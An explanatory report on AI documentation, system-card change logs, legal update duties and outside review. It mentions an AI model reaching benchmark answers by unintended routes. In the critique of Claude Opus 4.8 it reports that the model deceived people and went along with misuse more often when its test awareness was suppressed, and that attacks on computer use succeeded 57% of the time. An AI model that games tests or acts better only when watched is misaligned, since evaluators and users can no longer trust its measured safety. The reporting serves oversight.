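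Both sides often have reasons to withhold information. Usage logs may contain personal data that the law protects, and a developer may have promised business customers not to share their data. Companies also fear lawsuits and the loss of trade secrets. One participant observed that some people have an incentive to hide facts that would help society but embarrass them. Better templates won't remove these incentives, but a contract can do more by specifying the few figures that each side must send the other. The depot could report its monthly share of dim labels without sending any photographs.

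Other obstacles begin before release. One participant asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. Without a baseline, later measurements can't show whether performance has changed. Others asked how to keep technical and policy documents current as the system changes, how often to retest, and who must act on a bad result. One participant thought automatic pop-up surveys don't help much because most people ignore them and the unhappy ones answer.

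Rao and colleagues report what practitioners find difficult. Their counts measure how often a topic came up, not how common or serious the problem is. They worked from notes rather than recordings and leave most of the questions open. Even so, it is significant that specialists in the field were asking "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" in the spring of 2025.

### What developers put in their change logs

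Some developers publish a change log at the front of a system card, so readers can see what they update. The table sorts the entries from four of these logs: OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025), Opus 4.6 (2026) and Opus 4.8 (2026). A few entries could go in more than one column.

| System card | Entries | Corrections | Clarifications and editing | New test results | New deployment facts |
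|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over half of the 24 entries clarify or tidy the text. Both facts about deployment concern new products. OpenAI added an appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Always-on agents are a new use of an existing model, so the scope of every earlier test result needs rechecking. None of the entries gives the rate of a fault among real users, and all of them date from roughly the first month after release, which left little time for drift.

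Some corrections help readers more than others. The only entry for Opus 4.8 is a helpful one. Anthropic had written that a test limited the model to one million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and corrected this to say that the budget was unlimited. The score stayed the same, but without the correction, anyone repeating the test would have used the wrong setting.

The correction for Opus 4.5 is more serious. Anthropic had stated that it trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. It had actually combined the public training and test questions and split them again. The original chart showed scores on the public test set, so the model may have trained on some of those questions. Anthropic replaced the scores with results on semi-private questions that it had not used in training, and explained the mistake.

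A better cheating detector found that Opus 4.6 had reached some answers by unintended routes on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. In the single-agent test, Anthropic marked three such answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent test, the detector flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model got eight right, so this score also fell by 0.24 points, from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points. Readers can tell that the two scores were corrected under different rules only because the log describes the procedure.

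OpenAI's correction is harder to use. The company logged that a misconfiguration had affected Astra's HealthBench scores and that the card now has revised values, but it didn't give the old values or describe the misconfiguration. A hospital that noted the score in early September can see that it needs the new one, but can't tell whether the same fault might affect its own set-up.

In one of its clarifications, made six days after release, OpenAI specified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. This matters because good results on those tests are stronger evidence than good results on tests that might have influenced the training. The first readers of the card could not tell which tests were which.

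A card's log may be short because the company publishes later findings elsewhere. Anthropic puts later findings about risk in periodic Risk Reports, which cover all its current models, and uses each new system card to explain how the new model changes that assessment. This way, it doesn't have to revise a dozen old cards. But someone who opens an older model's card won't see what the company has learned since, unless the card links to it.

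### Legal duties to update

Several laws and official schemes require or encourage updates, but they differ in what sets one off.

| Rule | What sets off an update | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, post-market monitoring | Performance data throughout a high-risk system's life | Tied to high-risk rules that start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, substantial modification | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a change of purpose | The same |
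| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Anything that materially undermines the case for the model's safety | Published in July 2025; developers choose whether to sign |
| US FDA change control plans | A modification that the manufacturer described in advance | Available to makers of medical devices; optional |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | In force since January 2026 |

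Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), on monitoring after release, comes closest to covering drift. The developer must collect data on the system's performance throughout its life, from deployers or other sources, and analyse them to judge whether the system still complies. The technical documentation includes a monitoring plan.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, delayed and loosened this duty. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt binding rules on what a plan must contain. Now the Commission only has to issue guidance with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendments, late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance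 more burdensome than expected.

The high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after they take effect, although developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore use a hiring tool from 2026 for years without coming under the new duties, as long as the tool's design did not change significantly, even if the applicants and the jobs did.

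Under the Act, a *substantial modification* is a change after release that the developer did not plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment, but a developer whose system keeps learning in use can avoid this for changes it set out beforehand. A customer who makes a substantial modification takes over the developer's duties. The European Union now requires the original developer to tell that customer about "known limitations and failure modes" and to supply documents and access for testing. The original developer is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so one sentence in the terms of use may free it from having to share what it knows.

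The code of practice for general-purpose models is more demanding on paper. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks, and must update it when they have reason to think their case for accepting those risks no longer holds. The code's examples include new tools, a material change in how people use the model, serious incidents, and developments that undermine the external validity of the tests. Under that last example, a newly discovered difference between test and use is a reason to revise the report. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. It also updates the reports on its most capable models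 at least every six months, with some exceptions. Customers may never see these revisions, because the reports go to the regulator.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to a medical device in advance. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the device's maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company could plan to retrain an X-ray model on images from new scanners and release the retrained model only if it meets a stated accuracy. However, the plan covers changes to the device, not changes in a hospital's patients.

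SB 53 requires developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The largest developers must also review their safety framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with their reasons. The law doesn't require developers to revise a model's transparency report when people start using the model differently.

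### Triggers, owners and version numbers

Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether to retest on a schedule or in response to events. A workable scheme does both and makes someone responsible for each trigger.

| Trigger | Who watches for it | What the entry's owner does |
|---|---|---|
| The stability index for light passes 0.1 | The depot's shift engineer | Orders an extra check of 400 labels |
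| A check finds accuracy below 76% or above 86% | The depot manager | Adds a new measurement and looks for the cause |
| The company plans to change the model, the camera or the rule for doubtful labels | The company's release manager | Repeats the affected tests before installation and starts a new version of the record |
| Staff want to use the system for something else | The depot manager | Writes a new scope, marked "not examined" until someone tests it |
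| Anyone finds a mistake in an entry | Everyone who has a copy | Corrects it and tells all recipients |
| Six months pass with no other trigger | The company's head of testing | Confirms the entry or marks it as expired |

The upper limit of 86% is there because an entry also becomes false when results improve. A depot that keeps extra sorters on the roster after the new lamps have solved the problem is wasting money. Without the six-month rule, a reader couldn't tell an entry that someone confirmed last week from one that everybody has forgotten.

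The record's version number should identify both the system and the state of the record, so that 3.2-1 is the first record for version 3.2 of the system. Old entries stay in the record. It lists each change with its type, its date and, for a correction, the date from which the old figure was wrong. When the system changes, the owner goes through the existing entries and, for each one, either repeats the measurement or writes down why the change can't have affected it. For a language model, a new system prompt or filter counts as a change to the system even if the model's name stays the same.

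By the summer of 2027, the night depot's record might look like this:

| Date | Record | Kind of change | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2026 | 3.2-1 | First entry | 95% of labels under 100 lux; forecast 80.9% |
| 20 January 2027 | 3.2-2 | New measurement | New lamps; 20% of labels under 100 lux; forecast 94.4% |
| 3 March 2027 | 3.3-1 | New version | Version 3.3 reads 97% of well-lit labels and 84% of dim ones; forecast still 94.4% |
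| 15 April 2027 | 3.3-2 | Correction | The light meter was faulty in January, and 30% of labels were under 100 lux; forecast 93.1%, and 92.6% for January to March |
| 1 June 2027 | 3.3-3 | New scope | Returns desk, mostly handwritten labels: not examined |

The March entry records that version 3.3 is slightly worse than the old version in good light and better in poor light, which the forecast alone would not show. A depot with bright lamps might prefer to keep the old version. The April correction gives two figures because the faulty reading also affected the forecast for version 3.2, which the depot no longer runs. The manager needs the version 3.2 figure to understand why February's rosters were too short.

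## Whether written records change decisions

A record of the light at the night depot is worth keeping only if it changes someone's decision. The case for such records rests on five premises: developers know how use differs from the test, they write the differences down, readers find and understand the entries, readers act on them, and the resulting decisions are better. At the depot, this would mean that an engineer measures the light, the head of testing files the entry, the manager reads it and schedules extra sorters, and fewer parcels go to the wrong city.

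A developer could do reasonably well at every step and still help few readers. If each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time once the previous one has succeeded, a difference leads to a better decision only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These rates are invented for illustration.

Writing a record may also change what the writer does before any customer reads it. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposals for documenting AI and 22 papers with evidence on how such documents work. The proposals' designers hoped to inform readers, but also to make developers think about harms, help teams work together and make development more careful. Winecoff and Bogen conclude that direct evidence that documentation improves governance is limited. Only eight of the 37 proposals came with empirical evidence, and most of the others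 came with only an example of a completed template.

### What developers know and write down

Developers know their own test settings better than they know their customers' workplaces. Winecoff and Bogen report that people far from where a system is used often struggle to account for what matters there, and that details nobody wrote down during development are slow to reconstruct and easy to get wrong.

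Staff turnover makes this worse. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) examined a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and one user wanted concrete information about its effects but could not get any.

Even a developer that knows of a difference may not record it. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models hosted in October 2022 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 32,111 had a model card, although those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among the top 100 cards, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation. Liang and colleagues detected the sections by keyword, so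 they measured whether a card covered a topic but not how well.

The June 2026 audit by Reuel and colleagues covered about 102,000 public scores for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and found that 96.5% of the results were missing a basic setting. The usual omissions were the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. Documentation for the median benchmark was 10.7% complete, equivalent to three of 28 fields.

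Neither figure measures how well developers document differences from real use. A developer could report every setting of a test that doesn't resemble real use, or describe in detail how a test differs from real use but omit a setting such as temperature. The figures may also overstate how much information is missing. The audit took its results from leaderboards, testing software and direct contributions. It took its benchmark descriptions from automatically generated cards, which it could match to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Information that a developer gave only in a PDF could therefore count as absent.

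Outsiders still need the settings to compare a test with their own use of a model. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the audit had reports from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The developers' reports contained none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators' reports contained 16.6% of them on average. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for, but without the settings a buyer can't tell which of two conflicting scores came from a test closer to its own set-up.

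*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about how they build, test and distribute their models. The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Companies tended to publish test results but gave little detail about their methods, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. How people use the models after release was also among the topics companies disclosed least about, so outsiders often lack information on deployment conditions.

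The fall from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret. According to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored some companies for the first time. Some companies also stopped disclosing information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

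The differences between companies are more informative. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The top three all sell mainly to businesses, which fits Winecoff and Bogen's finding that organisations rarely prioritise documentation unless a regulation requires it or a client asks for it. The night depot's best chance of getting separate results for dim labels is to ask before signing the contract.

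### How people read and use the documents

Many AI practitioners only glance at a document before asking a colleague, according to Winecoff and Bogen, and user interface designers often prefer to talk to the data scientists directly. Talking to colleagues works well inside one company, where people can use a short document to work out what to ask. A hospital that buys a model from an outside company may have nobody to ask about an unclear entry.

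In one study that Winecoff and Bogen describe, non-technical practitioners used a model's documentation to judge its risks, and a significant proportion couldn't correctly identify what the model was for. In other studies, people understood more when they could try the model or open extra explanations as needed. For the parcel system, a page where a manager enters the share of dim labels and sees the expected number of errors may work better than a formula.

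The information can also be hard to find. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, tried to collect consistent test details for three popular models and found them scattered across papers, appendices, code repositories and blog posts. They propose a one-page summary, placed wherever people get the model, listing the languages tested, the ability each benchmark measures, the scores and the wording of the questions. A Danish company could see whether anyone had tested a model in Danish. But the summary has no field for the conditions of use, so a developer could mention a condition such as a dim depot only in the footnotes.

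Reuel and colleagues built a similar tool, with a plain-language version for policymakers. One interviewee called the time it saves "huge". But people are often polite when a tool's makers ask about it, and the researchers have not yet systematically tested how well readers use it.

In one study, some practitioners received documentation for a dataset and others did not. Those with the documentation were more likely to raise ethical concerns on their own, but the others often recognised similar concerns once the researcher asked. The documentation worked as a reminder, much as the researcher's question did. Both groups struggled to turn concerns into concrete plans. If records of how evaluation differs from real-world use work similarly, a field for the planned action and the person responsible may matter as much as the description of the difference. Shen and colleagues had a more encouraging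 result with Wikipedia communities, whose members discussed a model's trade-offs while documenting it. Winecoff and Bogen report that this led to more informed decisions about the model's design and use.

Liang and colleagues tested more directly whether model cards affect behaviour by writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none. They compared the change in downloads, over three weeks before and after, with that of 92 similar models. Downloads of the models with new cards rose moderately relative to the others. People evidently respond to documentation, but more downloads don't mean better choices, since a card that warned away users the model didn't suit would have improved their decisions and lowered downloads.

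None of these experiments tested whether buyers or clinicians make better decisions when they learn that a system's test conditions differ from its real-world use. The evidence here on that question is limited, and a recent US policy change shows that this lack of evidence can have consequences.

### The end of mandatory model cards in US health records

From January 2025, certified health-record software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. These included the intended patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance and monitoring plans, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

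In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) abolished its model card requirement, effective around the end of the year. The final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), is broadly intended to reduce burden and support innovation. The law firm Reed Smith reports that when ONC proposed dropping the cards, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label in a letter on the proposal.

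ONC had a point that the requirement's benefit had not been demonstrated, but that doesn't show the requirement had no benefit. It had been in force for only about a year when the agency proposed to end it, which left researchers little time to study its effects. The comparison with a nutrition label doesn't supply the missing evidence. A shopper can compare two cereals by their labels alone, while a hospital that reads a sepsis model's test results still has to work out whether its own patients resemble those in the test.

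The savings also don't show whether the model cards were worth their cost. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, gives a figure of $1.55 billion for the whole rule, which removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven others. Readers can't work out the cost of the model cards from that total.

### Disclaimers, paperwork and secrecy

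A written warning can protect the developer more than the user, because the developer can point to it if a customer has an accident. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers such as "not intended for production" in 89.2% of the limitations sections among the top 100 cards, compared with 11.6% across all cards. Some disclaimers are useful, such as one telling doctors that a model is not a diagnostic tool, but it would be unfair to blame a depot manager for ignoring one as vague as "performance may vary".

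A specific entry makes it harder to shift the blame. Once the parcel company has written down a forecast of 80.9%, it can't later say that it expected the depot's results to match the advertised 96.2%. Companies may avoid such entries for that reason. Winecoff and Bogen think it plausible that practitioners fear legal trouble or bad publicity if outsiders see the harms they have listed.

Documentation can also turn into form-filling. Practitioners in the studies that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed sometimes copied text from other systems' documentation or left questions blank instead of looking for the answers. Dhar and colleagues warn of "compliance washing", in which a developer satisfies a regulator by disclosing something incomplete or flattering. Forecasts partly remedy this because they can turn out to be wrong. An accuracy figure copied from another product probably won't be true of the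 new one, though a vague warning still would be. OpenAI's researchers, for example, published where the forecasts from their deployment simulation were wrong as well as where they were right, although outsiders couldn't have checked the forecasts themselves.

The amount of work depends on what a developer needs to find out. The cards that Liang and colleagues added took an average of 40 minutes each to write, without any new tests. A visit to the depot or a trial with patients takes far more work. The people who do this work often gain little from it, because the benefit goes to readers and, as Winecoff and Bogen found, promotions tend to depend on building products.

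Automation can reduce some of the work. Software can log a test's temperature with almost no effort, so effort is a poor excuse for its absence from 93.9% of the results in Reuel and colleagues' audit. Secrecy isn't a much better one, since a competitor would learn very little from the temperature. Recording why a developer chose a particular test, or what a sorter said about shiny tape, takes more time because software can't easily do it.

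### Problems that no model document can fix

A project can fail even when its developers have documented the model well. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects in a large national school system. One estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs, so that schools can refer children who may need help. The team collected data and built an early model within two months. Expanding data collection to more schools then took more than six months, because each site required approvals and coordination, and the school calendar limited when staff could do the work.

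The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud to find early signs of learning difficulties. The team dropped its first idea because the data didn't exist. Before any wider use, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening, and a formal way to refer children to qualified staff.

Both projects had to produce model documentation and an impact assessment, and both were still in limited use when Legara and colleagues wrote about them. Even a high accuracy figure would not have supplied the missing approvals or specialists. Keeping the school project at the pilot stage may have been the right decision, because labeling a child as at risk when nobody at the school can help may do more harm than good. A record could include the reviewers' conditions, since these are also deployment conditions. For example, an entry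 could read "Tested with a specialist available for referral; most schools have none," although someone would still have to hire the specialists.

In other cases, the people who see a problem have no power to fix it. Winecoff and Bogen cite a study of data work in which staff recognised that racial identity is complex, but the organisation still sorted people into fixed, mutually exclusive categories because of business demands. At a large company that Kim and colleagues studied, leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI and pushed for a tool to tag business documents, despite little evidence that it was feasible. One of its designers described this as "building something that no one was asking for", and the company never put the tool into use. A careful record of the tool's accuracy would not have addressed the lack of demand among its intended users.

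### Outside review

Publishing a detailed record lets outsiders challenge it. In June 2026 a critic posted a close reading of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that accepted most of the measurements but disputed some of the conclusions. The table lists three of the disagreements, with Anthropic's position as the critic describes it.

| What the card contains | Anthropic's position | The critic's objection |
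|---|---|---|
| With safeguards on, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 57% of the time when the model was operating a computer, compared with 14.3% for Opus 4.7 | Safeguards make up for the model's lower resistance to attack | On this test they did not |
| When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness, the model deceived people and went along with misuse somewhat more often | Awareness of a test may make the model modestly more honest and thorough | Some of that honesty may then be missing in real use |
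| Opus 4.7, a close relative, helped to screen and grade Opus 4.8 | A check found no large bias towards work labelled as Claude's | The check can't detect mistakes that both models make |

The critic could make the second objection only because Anthropic had published an experiment that complicated its own account. In a control reported in the card, the researchers suppressed patterns that should have had no effect, but suppressing one of them reduced the model's mentions of being tested about as much as suppressing the patterns under study did, which weakened Anthropic's explanation. The critic argues that the finding is troubling either way: if test awareness caused the change in behaviour, results in use may be worse than in the test, and if it didn't, the method can't measure what Anthropic wanted to measure.

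The critic concludes that some claims about Opus 4.8 are more confident than the methods justify, but stresses that none of this shows the model to be unsafe. Given the attack results, a customer planning to let the model operate a computer would have good reason to test its own safeguards first. There is no sign that the critique changed anything at Anthropic, and the one correction in the card's change log concerns a token limit. The critic also had to rely on what Anthropic chose to publish. The UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs ran their own tests on the model, but the outside versions of Anthropic's main audit covered fewer scenarios.

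Third-party assurance would give outsiders more access. In Kim and colleagues' procedure, an independent assessor interviews people ranging from the organisation's leaders to those the system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then rates each stage of the work, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and recommends improvements. The assessor can also conclude that the organisation gave too little access for an evaluation, which readers of a published card may never find out.

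Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on the document-tagging tool and the housing tool, interviewing 11 people. They then asked six experts for their opinions. They found problems in the pilots, including the lack of demand for the tagging tool. But they did the assessments themselves, didn't collect performance results, and describe their evidence as exploratory. The company had already shut down the tagging tool, so the assessment came too late to affect that decision.

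Organisations may rarely volunteer for third-party assurance. One expert, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" doing so, since internal teams know the business and the system better. Those teams do know more, but they also have an interest in the result. Kim and colleagues also worry that companies will use assurance for show, and suggest studying whether regularly publishing the reports would pressure them to improve. If an organisation can afford only one assessment, they recommend doing it before development begins. At that stage, an assessor could have asked the staff whether they wanted their documents tagged.
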